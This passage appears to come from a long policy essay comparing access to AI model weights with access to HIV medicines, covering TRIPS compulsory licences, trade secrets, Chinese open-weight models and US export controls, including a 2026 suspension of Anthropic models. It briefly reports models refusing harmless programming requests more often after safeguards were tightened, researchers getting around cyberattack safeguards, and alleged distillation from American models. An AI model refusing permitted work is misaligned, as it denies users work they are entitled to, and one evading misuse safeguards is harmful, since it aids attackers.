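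Neither study settles the matter, because companies that expect to lose patents regularly may behave differently from those that lose a few unexpectedly. But licences in poor countries can't reduce research budgets much, because Africa accounts for only one or two per cent of world drug sales. The worry is more reasonable if the United States or Germany uses compulsory licences routinely.

CSIS's argument about technical help is better supported. During the bird flu scare of 2005, several governments threatened to license Roche's antiviral drug Tamiflu. None of them obtained extra supplies that way, because few manufacturers knew how to make it. Supply grew only after Roche chose partners in China and India and shared the process. CSIS also cites a 2019 study in which more people got hepatitis C treatment in countries covered by Gilead's voluntary licences than in countries outside them.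 That comparison can't show that voluntary licences do better than compulsory ones.

### The COVID waiver and a new kind of complaint

In October 2020 India and South Africa proposed that the WTO suspend patents, trade secrets and some other rights on all COVID-19 products until most people were immune. Members argued until June 2022, when they adopted a waiver that covered only vaccine patents and mainly freed developing countries from the limit on exports for five years. Vaccine supply already exceeded demand when the waiver was adopted, and no country is known to have used it. Members later failed to agree on extending it to tests and treatments.

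Countries that issue compulsory licences may now face another legal risk. Under general WTO rules, a government can complain that a measure has deprived it of benefits it expected, even if the measure broke no rule. TRIPS barred these "non-violation" complaints for its first five years, and members kept extending the ban until it lapsed in 2026. Article 31bis still bars them against export licences that follow its rules, but ordinary compulsory licences have no explicit protection.

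The legal risk to compulsory licences for medicines is probably small. TRIPS openly permits them, so a government challenging one would struggle to argue that it never expected it. A government that lost such a case wouldn't have to withdraw its measure, although it might owe compensation. A law that forced AI developers to hand over their weights would be more open to challenge, since nothing in TRIPS gave governments reason to expect it.

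### Permission without know-how

The mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 are the best test of what a patent licence leaves out. In 2021 the WHO set up a centre in South Africa to develop such a vaccine and teach manufacturers in other developing countries to make it. Moderna had already promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, so the centre had much of what a compulsory licence would have given it. But Moderna refused to share its manufacturing methods, and so did BioNTech, Pfizer's partner.

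The scientists had to work out the process from published research. By early 2022 they had made small laboratory batches of a vaccine based on Moderna's, but they still had no approved product when the COVID-19 emergency ended. Baker thinks trade secrets may now be a bigger obstacle than patents for complex medicines like this one.

The South African team could at least start from the vaccine's published genetic sequence, but a team trying to copy a closed AI model would have no equivalent. Nobody can exactly repeat the training run that produced the weights without the developer's data, code and settings, and users can infer very little about the weights from the model's answers. Distillation, which trains a new model on those answers, usually yields only a weaker imitation.

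Patents hardly restrict access to AI models. Google has an American patent on the transformer, the design behind almost every modern language model, but its rivals build transformers anyway, so a compulsory licence on that patent would not give a university in Nairobi anything it doesn't already have.

### What law could compel a developer to hand over weights?

Trade secrets come under Article 39 of TRIPS, which has no provision for compulsory licences. It requires countries to let owners stop others from acquiring or using their secrets "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". A government order to share a secret in return for payment is arguably not a dishonest commercial practice, so TRIPS may allow it. National laws rarely provide for such orders. Of the 15 middle-income countries that Baker studied, only Turkey requires a patent owner to share the information that a compulsory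 licensee needs. American trade agreements with Singapore and Australia rule out forcing patent owners to share such know-how.

The least developed countries don't have to apply Article 39 of TRIPS, which protects trade secrets, until July 2034. Malawi, which is one of them, could therefore refuse to protect AI companies' secrets without breaking the agreement. But the weights are on servers in the United States and elsewhere, where Malawi's law has no force.

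Competition law has occasionally forced companies to reveal secrets. In 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to give rivals the technical information they needed to make their server software work with Windows. Microsoft resisted for years and paid more than €1 billion in further fines. It had to provide only specifications, not its source code. European courts also generally require that what a rival wants be indispensable, so a closed model would rarely meet the test while open-weight models are less than a year behind.

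Some governments can commandeer products in an emergency. In February 2026 the US defence department threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make Anthropic supply its models without the company's limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. It instead labelled the company a supply chain risk. This is probably the closest any government has come to taking a frontier model out of its developer's control, and the dispute was about how the military could use the model. No government is publicly known to have ordered a developer to release its weights so that others could run them.

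A country could instead make disclosure of model weights a condition of doing business there. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, but the Commission can't pass the model on to European companies. Trade agreements may block stronger requirements. The one between the United States, Mexico and Canada, for example, generally bans demands for source code as a condition of sale, though it is unclear whether weights count as source code.

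The larger obstacle is that the developer can leave the country instead of complying. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company earns $20 million a year there and would lose $5 billion if its weights leaked. If handing over a copy adds even a 1% chance of a leak, the expected loss is $50 million, so the company would do better to give up more than two years of profit than to hand over the weights. India might have a large enough market to make the demand credible. Zambia would lose its hosted access, and its clinics would be harmed faster than Thai patients were when Abbott withdrew its drugs.

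A government might try to seize a copy of the weights from a data centre on its own territory, but the developer could encrypt them or delete them remotely before anyone could copy them. A law that allowed seizure would also discourage developers from hosting their models there, which would hurt hospitals that need to keep patient records in the country.

Article 31 provides for a royalty and for ending the licence once the need has passed, but these safeguards would also do little about a leaked model. A more realistic order would require the developer to keep serving customers on fair terms, without handing over the weights. Such an order would resemble the Microsoft order and would have met the needs of the clinics in Nairobi. It would still fail if the developer's own government banned the service. For example, a Kenyan court order would have been unlikely to keep Anthropic's models available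 after the US order of June 2026.

### The security exception

Article 73 lets a country protect its "essential security interests" by setting aside its TRIPS obligations, but only in certain circumstances, including war "or other emergency in international relations" and trade in arms or military supplies. A country with a good claim could refuse to protect an AI company's trade secrets without breaking the treaty.

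The leading case arose after Saudi Arabia broke off relations with Qatar in 2017. Saudi Arabia prevented beIN, a Qatari broadcaster that showed football, from hiring Saudi lawyers, and did not prosecute pirates who were rebroadcasting its channels. In 2020 a WTO panel ruled that the break in relations was a genuine emergency and that it justified preventing beIN from hiring lawyers. The panel ruled that the emergency did not justify the failure to prosecute, because it saw no plausible connection between the two.

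On this reasoning, a country whose power grid was under attack from a neighbour might be able to justify suspending protection for a model that could help defend the grid, but a country that wanted a cheaper model for its schools could not. Even where the exception applies, it only removes a treaty obligation, and the country would still have to obtain the weights.

The exception is much more useful to the countries where the developers are based. It also allows a government to withhold any information whose disclosure "it considers contrary to its essential security interests", which leaves most of the judgement to the government. The United States could therefore refuse to help another country obtain an American model, and that country would have few grounds for complaint under TRIPS.

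### India's proposal on training data

India has proposed a compulsory licence for AI, but it would not give anyone access to a model. In December 2025 a committee set up by its commerce ministry recommended that developers have an automatic right to train on any copyrighted work they can lawfully access, without authors or publishers being able to refuse. Developers that made money from their models would pay royalties to a central body, which would distribute them to the owners of the works.

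Newspapers, novelists and musicians would therefore lose the right to refuse the use of their work for training. The proposal would let OpenAI train on an Indian newspaper's archive for a fee, but it would give an Indian hospital no new right to the resulting weights.

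## Rival suppliers: generic manufacturers and Chinese open-weight developers

A country that can't get one company's model weights can often download another's. The main rival suppliers of AI to poorer countries are Chinese developers that publish their weights. Indian drug companies gave HIV programmes a similar choice in the early 2000s by selling copies of medicines that the patent owners had priced far beyond the programmes' budgets. Discounts, licences and legal threats all work differently when the buyer can go to another supplier.

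### What an outside supplier changes

A rival limits what a seller can charge, because a buyer won't pay more than the rival's price plus the cost of switching. In an invented example, a health ministry uses a hosted model. A rival's open model would cost $40,000 a year to run, and moving the ministry's software to it would cost $90,000 once. Over three years that averages $70,000 a year, so the current seller can't charge more than that for an equally good service. Without the rival, it could charge as much as the ministry could afford.

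Compulsory licences also depend on rival manufacturers, because permission to copy a drug is useless unless somebody can make it. Brazil could carry out its threat to issue a compulsory licence for efavirenz in 2007 because Indian factories were already producing the drug. Patent owners are probably also more willing to grant voluntary licences when the alternative is a competitor that pays them nothing.

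But a supplier outside an arrangement also weakens its restrictions, because an attacker whom one developer has refused can turn to another.

### HIV treatment from $10,000 to $35

In early 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a three-drug HIV treatment for $350 per patient per year. The patent owners' lowest announced price for the same drugs was about $1,000, according to 't Hoen and colleagues. The owners negotiated discounts country by country and mostly kept them private. Cipla offered everyone the same public price, so any health minister could see how much of the brand price was markup.

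| Year | Treatment | Price per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Brand-name combination | $10,000–15,000 |
| 2001 | Cipla's offer | $350 |
| 2003 | Indian generics, older combination | $414 (in 2008 dollars) |
| 2008 | Indian generics, older combination | $74 |
| 2017 | Generic dolutegravir combination | about $75 |
| 2023 | Generic dolutegravir combination | under $45 |
| 2026 | Generic dolutegravir combination | under $35 |

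Buyers in 2003 paid roughly what Cipla had offered, about $350 in 2003 dollars, although the figure in the table looks like an increase. The pill in the last three rows is a better medicine than the one that cost $74. Clayden's *First-line ART drops below US $45 a year for low-income countries* gives the pill's price ceiling for 2017. The 2023 cut came through competitive tenders, according to The Global Fund's *Global Fund Agreements Substantially Reduce the Price of First-line HIV Treatment* (2023).

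Competition among Indian manufacturers accounted for much of the fall in HIV medicine prices. *A lifeline to treatment* (Waning, Diedrichsen and Moon, 2010) analysed 17,646 purchases of these medicines by 115 countries. Between 2003 and 2008 the number of Indian manufacturers in the data rose from four to ten, and by 2008 their combination of HIV medicines cost between an eighth and a quarter of the brand-name price. The study covers only donor-funded purchases, so it leaves out the large government programmes in Brazil, Thailand and South Africa. It also attributes part of the fall in prices to campaigners, governments and foundations.

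The cheap offer didn't reach everyone at once. *Medicines and vaccines for the world's poorest* compares the price of another three-drug treatment in several countries in May 2001 and May 2002. The price fell from $12,569 to $1,484 in Haiti, but only from $6,251 to $5,583 in El Salvador, and it barely changed in Mexico. The figures don't show why the declines differed, but they do show that a low price in Mumbai didn't guarantee a low price in El Salvador.

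### India's patent law before and after 2005

Until 2005 India granted patents on ways of making a medicine but not on the medicine itself. A company that found another way to make the same molecule could sell it in India and export it to any country where no patent blocked it. Chien (2007), in *HIV/AIDS Drugs for Sub-Saharan Africa*, examined 2,162 orders from 2004 to 2006 and found that 85% of the generics came from India. Most of the rest came from a South African company working mainly under voluntary licences.

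The law also let Indian manufacturers make a better product. In rich countries, three companies owned the patents on stavudine, lamivudine and nevirapine, so anyone who wanted to combine the drugs there had to negotiate with all three. Indian manufacturers did not need to negotiate, and they put the drugs in one pill that was easier to take and ship. American regulators did not approve a three-in-one pill of drugs from different owners until 2006.

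When the TRIPS deadline came in 2005, India's parliament limited the new patents by setting a high standard for them and letting anyone oppose an application. Patients' groups used these rules to block several patents on HIV drugs. Novartis challenged the law after India refused it a patent on its leukaemia drug Glivec, and lost in the Supreme Court in 2013.

The old drugs stayed cheap, but newer ones were more expensive. In 2008 Indian generic versions of the tenofovir-based treatments that the WHO would soon recommend cost $246 to $309 a year, more than three times as much as the older combination. Patents were probably only part of the reason, since production was still small. Brand-name companies also kept 81% of the donor-funded market for protease inhibitors, the drugs that patients needed when their first treatment failed.

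Indian companies now make the standard dolutegravir pill under ViiV's licence. They are still the main source of HIV medicines for poorer countries, but they supply recent drugs mostly to countries that the patent owner has agreed to. This is why Colombia needed a compulsory licence for dolutegravir.

### Donor money and quality checks

Even at $350, most African health ministries could not have paid for everyone who needed treatment. Donors supplied the money, mainly through the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria and the American programme PEPFAR. *Affordability of adult HIV/AIDS treatment in developing countries* reports that recorded spending on adult HIV drugs rose from $63 million in 2003 to $1.53 billion in 2015. By then about 99% of the treatments bought were generic.

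Donors also needed to know that the pills worked. The WHO began checking HIV medicines in 2001, and the US Food and Drug Administration later created a review process for generics that PEPFAR wanted to buy. Inspectors visited the factories, and reviewers examined studies of whether the body absorbed the generic as it did the original. Ministries in countries with small drug regulators could rely on the results. Generics rose from 15% of PEPFAR's HIV drug purchases in 2005 to 89% in 2008, and buying them saved an estimated $323 million over four years.

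In 2004 these checks led the WHO to take several Indian HIV drugs off its approved list because the studies behind them were unreliable. But by the end of 2009 the WHO and the American regulator had approved 57 adult combination pills from Indian generic companies, compared with eight from all other manufacturers.

The low price still depends on donors. About 9.2 million people with HIV were not receiving treatment in 2024, according to the *Future of HIV Markets Forum Post-Meeting Report* (2026) by Unitaid and the Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI), which helps countries buy medicines. After several donors cut funding in 2025, the number of adults starting treatment fell by 9% across eight countries in CHAI's *HIV Market Impact Memo* (2026), although the total on treatment barely changed. More countries now buy separately, and Unitaid and CHAI warn that this could raise prices, which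 large joint orders had kept low.

### Who publishes the strongest open models

In December 2026 the most capable open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) puts it about three months behind the best closed model. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on 1 December and was about six months behind. Alibaba has published more than 460 Qwen models, and DeepSeek remains a major Chinese supplier. The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October (The Next Web, October 2026).

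Moonshot also sells hosted access to Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Publishing the weights lets other companies sell the same service, much as several factories can make the same generic. Moonshot has its own reasons to allow this. When it launched the earlier Kimi K3 in July, demand overwhelmed its computers within three days and it stopped taking new subscribers. Outside hosts could spread the model much further than Moonshot could on its own machines (Krywko 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*).

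Few institutions in poorer countries could run a model as large as Kimi K3 themselves. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Even compressed to half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, which would require the memory of eighteen of the larger A100 chips. Most local work therefore starts from much smaller models, and Qwen is popular in large part because it comes in a range of sizes.

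### Adoption in Africa, Asia and Latin America

Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead, according to Lambert and Brand (2026), who studied downloads, adapted versions and use through hosting companies. Hugging Face (2026) found that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from its site over a year.

Alibaba counts more than three billion downloads of Qwen in six months and over 300,000 models that other people have derived from it (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Hugging Face counts about half as many derived models, which is still far more than the 83,000 based on Google's models. These figures don't show how many people use Qwen, because automated systems download the same files repeatedly and many derived models are experiments that hardly anyone uses.

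Good evidence from developing countries is harder to find. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) reports that many African developers have turned to Chinese open models. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people elsewhere. That estimate covers DeepSeek's free chatbot, so it is better evidence that people want a free service than that they want the model weights.

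The government-backed programme AI Singapore has built versions of its South-east Asian language model on both Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Many governments in the region are likely to use more than one supplier in this way, according to The Straits Times' *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026). The essay warns that a cheap trial can still leave a public agency stuck with one supplier once its staff and software depend on it.

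Latin America is more mixed. Latam-GPT, a regional model led by Chile's national AI centre, builds on Meta's Llama. Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's share of use at about half in Cuba, where the main American companies don't offer their chatbots. We would expect a rival supplier to gain most where the usual seller refuses to sell.

### Why Sunflower's developer used both Qwen and Gemma

Sunbird AI, a non-profit in Kampala, makes language models for Uganda, whose people speak dozens of languages that big developers have mostly neglected. *Sunflower* (2025) describes two models, of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, that Sunbird built on Alibaba's Qwen 3 and released for anyone to use. Sunbird did not need approval from Alibaba or the Chinese government for the project.

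For newer work, Sunbird used Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. Munga says the small Gemma models cost about as much to train as Qwen 3 but need less computing power to run, fit on a phone and can handle speech, which is important in areas where many people can't read. Crane AI Labs, which is building offline tools for the region, chose Gemma for its Swahili model for similar reasons, according to Google DeepMind's *Swahili Gemma 1B from Crane AI Labs bridges the gap*. Google has an interest in promoting Gemma, but the reasons are plausible.

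Sunbird AI kept using Qwen, however, and in 2026 released preview models built on both Qwen and Gemma. *Sunflower-Gemma4-E2B* covers 69 languages and accepts recordings of up to 30 seconds. *Sunflower-Qwen3.5-9B* handles only text, in 67 languages, but translates better. On a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how closely a translation matches a human one, it averaged 0.56 for Luganda and 0.49 for Acholi, against 0.47 and 0.35 for the Gemma version. The Qwen version is also larger, so the gap may have little to do with who made the base model.

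A compressed copy of the Qwen version is about 8 gigabytes and runs on the chips that Google offers free to people who write code online. The Gemma version still makes about one speech-recognition error for every two words of Luganda and one for every six of Swahili, so a clinic would be unwise to rely on it yet.

Sunbird seems to choose the model that fits the task and the hardware, with little regard for which country it comes from. Munga thinks the same is true of African developers generally, and that American companies could win many of them over with better open models. A ministry choosing a frontier model would be at greater risk from depending on one country, because it would have fewer alternatives.

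### How secure is the Chinese supply?

A generic manufacturer makes money on every pill it sells, so it has a reason to keep making them. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives away its most expensive product and has to make money elsewhere, such as from subscriptions or cloud services. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability.

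Alibaba already withholds the weights of some of its best models. In mid-November 2026 it launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, according to a Bloomberg report that month. Alibaba says the model rivals the leading American ones. The launch is weak evidence that the company is retreating from open weights, because it also withheld earlier Max models while publishing smaller ones. But Qwen's popularity doesn't guarantee access to the weights of Alibaba's strongest model.

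The Chinese government could also restrict supply. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A foreign hospital could keep using a restricted model over the internet, but a Chinese company would need permission to install it on the hospital's servers.

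The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. So it would not affect the versions of Qwen and Kimi that people have already downloaded. Future releases are less certain, because officials could still refuse a licence under the simpler process. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

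If the supply stopped, the models already downloaded would slowly fall behind newer ones, and their flaws might go unfixed. But Sunbird could keep improving its own version for years.

### The American response

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a report on Chinese open models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They call the release of weights a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and say the strategy has entered its money-making stage. They compare it to the spread of Huawei's cheap telephone equipment, which American networks later had to remove at great expense.

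The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing, because Huawei's equipment needed parts and updates from Huawei, whereas someone who has Qwen's weights can run them without Alibaba. Hidden flaws are a more serious risk. The committees say Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss, which is possible for any model whose training outsiders can't inspect.

The report names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American users of Chinese models. It recommends keeping those models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). These limits would apply to Americans, so a developer in Kampala could still download Qwen, though some American cloud companies might become less willing to run it.

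The committees also admit that the United States had no open alternative as good and as cheap as buyers wanted. Congress had already taken up a bill in September to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)). Amazon released Ergo eleven days after the House report.

An American executive order of July 2025 set up an export programme, telling the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications for foreign buyers. The government can support the packages it chooses with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. For a country without data centres, such a package could be worth more than free weights, because it addresses the shortage of computing power. But the buyer would depend on American suppliers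 at every level, and on the American government's continued approval. The packages also suit governments and large companies better than a small organisation like Sunbird, which mainly needs a good small model and somewhere cheap to train it.

### Open models have no equivalent of drug approval

Generic HIV drugs had to satisfy a regulator before donors would buy them. No authority has to approve an open model before its developer publishes it, and no international body certifies models for health ministries the way the WHO certifies medicines. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models, including open ones, to assess serious risks, but the developers do the testing themselves.

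Users have to rely on whatever checks others choose to make. Sunbird publishes its scores for each language and warns that a speaker should verify output in languages where the model is weaker. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, asked Sunflower about China and Ugandan politics in a local language to see whether Qwen's origins affected the answers. These checks are useful, but neither organisation has the power to remove a faulty model from the market.

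A regulator for models would also have a harder job than a drug regulator, which mainly assesses whether a medicine is safe and effective for the patient who takes it. A model can work perfectly for the person using it and still be dangerous if that person wants to attack somebody else. Before a model is published, the regulator would need to assess both whether it is safe and effective for its users and whether they could use it to harm others.

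### Does rival supply make restriction pointless?

People who think one country can't usefully restrict its models point to Chinese developers. Rai notes that American export controls, including the brief ban on overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, did not appear to slow them. On this view, when the United States restricts a model, it loses customers and influence and clinics lose a good model, while attackers use a Chinese one.

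Like Gomes's objection that refused users go elsewhere, this argument is weaker where no equally capable open model exists yet. Restrictions may also delay the arrival of such a model. The House committees say that much of China's apparent progress comes from abilities extracted from American models. If they are right, an American developer that protects its model better also slows its rivals. But the committees are making a political case, and nobody has shown how much of Kimi's ability came from American models.

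Others accept that a restriction by one country won't last, and conclude that China has to join it. The history of HIV drugs partly supports this view. Patent owners could not control supply while India stayed outside international patent rules, and they regained much of their control over new drugs once TRIPS had brought India in. Bringing India in took ten years and the promise of membership in the world trading system, while AI developers produce a new generation of models every few months.

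An agreement on open weights would at least be easy to monitor, because a developer can't publish a model secretly and still expect people to use it. China also has some reasons to want one. Its draft export controls are partly meant to prevent misuse, and Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training without any treaty. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September and November 2026, but neither meeting is publicly known to have led to an agreement to hold back dangerous weights.

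China's agreement to stop releasing open models would not be enough either. By Raschka's figures, if Chinese developers had stopped publishing before Kimi K3.1 Pro, attackers would have had to use Ergo, a model about three months further behind. To gain more time, the US government would also have to restrict American open releases, but members of Congress are asking for more of them.

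## Restricting access by country or nationality

Export-control law lets the US government require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or know-how to foreigners. In June 2026 the government applied this law to two AI models, and within hours nobody could use them, including Americans. This is the best evidence so far of what happens when a government restricts access to a model by nationality.

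### What counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations are the main American export rules for civilian products that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover software and technical information as well as goods, so emailing a controlled chip design to Brazil counts as an export, just as shipping the chip would.

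A company can also export without sending anything abroad. If a firm in California shows a controlled design to an Indian engineer on its staff, the regulations treat this as a "deemed export" to India. The rule applies to any "foreign person", which broadly means anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a refugee. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rule goes by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer who was born in Iran and later became Canadian therefore counts as Canadian.

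Model weights fit these rules fairly well, because whoever receives the file has the technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that a control on weights would not cover ordinary users of a hosted model, because the weights stay on the developer's servers. It would cover a developer that installed its model in a Nairobi data centre, as well as foreign employees who handle the weights at headquarters.

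Hosted access is much harder to classify as an export. BIS published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

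Commerce could answer that users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. The Harvard essay replies that people can also reverse engineer a finished program into something like its source code, yet the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner the program inside the United States as a deemed export. This is a good reading of the existing rules, but it doesn't show that they are wise, given how many exchanges with Claude the Chinese developers are accused of collecting.

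Published weights are usually outside the regulations, because the rules exempt software that is already widely available. The exemption exists partly because American law protects free speech, and partly because no licence can control a file that anyone can download. Oddly, if the government controlled a model's weights, a developer would need a licence to give them privately to Ghana's health ministry, but might not need one to publish them for the whole world, including dangerous people.

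### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, the first American rule to put model weights on the export-control list. It covered closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, which few if any models had reached at the time. It also limited exports of advanced chips and sorted countries into three groups.

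| Group | Examples | Weights of the most capable closed models | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 allies | Britain, Germany, Japan | Companies based in the group could generally move them within it without a licence | Few limits |
| Most other countries | India, Brazil, Kenya, Poland | Normally needed a licence | Up to about 50,000 per country by 2027, with ways to get more |
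| Countries under US arms embargoes, and Macau | China, Russia, South Sudan, Haiti | Effectively barred | Effectively barred |

No developing country was in the top group, and most were in the middle one. Some of the poorest, including South Sudan, Somalia, Haiti and the Central African Republic, were in the bottom group with China and Russia. The United States had imposed arms embargoes on these poor countries mainly because of wars and political violence, which have little to do with whether a hospital in Haiti would pass an AI model on to others.

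The framework exempted open weights and closed models weaker than the best open one. The second exemption applied the idea of marginal risk, since a foreign buyer could get equal help by downloading the open model. The framework did not restrict hosted access either, so the clinics in Nairobi could have kept using GPT-4o. A middle-group country would mainly have found it harder to get a local copy of a top closed model, which matters most to a ministry that can't send patient records abroad.

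Supporters of the framework had a reasonable case. A ban that covers only China lets smugglers buy chips in Malaysia and send them on to China, and weights are easier to steal from a data centre with weak security. The framework rewarded better protection by offering more chips to companies that met security standards. It also had a generous exemption for small buyers, whose orders of up to about 1,700 top chips a year didn't count towards the national limit. At eighteen chips a copy, that is enough to run more than 90 copies of a model as large as Kimi K3.

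Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, opposed the rule. So did several governments in the middle group, including Poland, a NATO ally, and India, which Washington had promised closer technical cooperation. Critics also thought that countries facing limits would buy from China. DeepSeek strengthened this argument a week after the rule came out by publishing R1, a Chinese model that anyone put off by the licence requirement could download instead. R1 was weaker evidence against the limits on chips, because buyers had no comparable Chinese chips to switch to.

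Most poor countries would have lost little directly, because a country like Malawi was not going to buy 50,000 advanced chips. India, Brazil and Malaysia had more to lose. The framework's main weakness was that it rated whole countries, when the risk depended on particular buyers and facilities. Its exceptions for secure data centres only partly solved this problem and required a lot of paperwork.

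The Trump administration abandoned the framework in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. Commerce said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" (quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*), told officials not to enforce it, and promised a replacement. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed possibilities ranging from stricter licensing for the whole world to controls aimed only at smuggling hotspots. A year later, still no rule for model weights was in force, so officials had to improvise when they became alarmed about a particular model.

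### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected members of Project Glasswing. The US government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks.

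At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to have a licence to provide either model to any destination abroad or "to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

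Anthropic couldn't comply with the letter because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the order was a last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the finding narrow and says the government had provided only verbal evidence. The company later reported that several weaker models could do the same things, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7. If so, the order did little to keep these capabilities from foreign attackers, who could have downloaded Kimi.

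Anthropic was judging its own product, so its tests shouldn't settle the question. But four House members, from both parties, raised a similar point on 18 June, when they asked Commerce whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had similar abilities and whether officials had tested them all against one standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A month later Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, according to S&P Global (2026). He did not say how Fable 5 compared with its rivals.

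The legal basis was also uncertain. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and in private. BIS had often used such letters to stop sales of chips to China. Lutnick cited two grounds for this one: a rule about foreign military intelligence, which names particular countries such as China and Russia, and a power to set interim controls on emerging technology. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that he feared military intelligence users in those countries would get the models. However, the order applied equally to ordinary users elsewhere, such as a nurse in Canada. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds. A legal-technology company with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

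In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless makes the government's case that export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and that they are meant for frontier models with both civilian and military uses. This argument supports controlling a model's weights more strongly than it supports controlling the answers the model gives over the internet.

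The government relented in two steps. The first came on 26 June, when Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time", according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Under these terms, a French hospital still could not use Mythos 5, although a French engineer at an approved bank in New York could.

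Meanwhile, Anthropic strengthened Fable 5's safeguards, which made the model refuse harmless programming requests more often. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign members of Project Glasswing waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its promises, which included reporting malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

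### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

For OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, two White House offices instead asked the company to release it only to partners that officials had approved. It was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and began with 20 partners on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer".

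OpenAI said publicly that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. After more government testing, it released the model to everyone on 9 July. A White House official denied that anyone had given OpenAI permission, saying "no such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)).

The GPT-5.6 limits lasted 13 days and did less damage than the order to Anthropic, because nobody outside OpenAI had started using the model. A health ministry can plan around a late launch much more easily than around a sudden shutdown. But the limits still put foreign users last in line for access. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the first customers as a small set of US companies.

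### How people abroad responded

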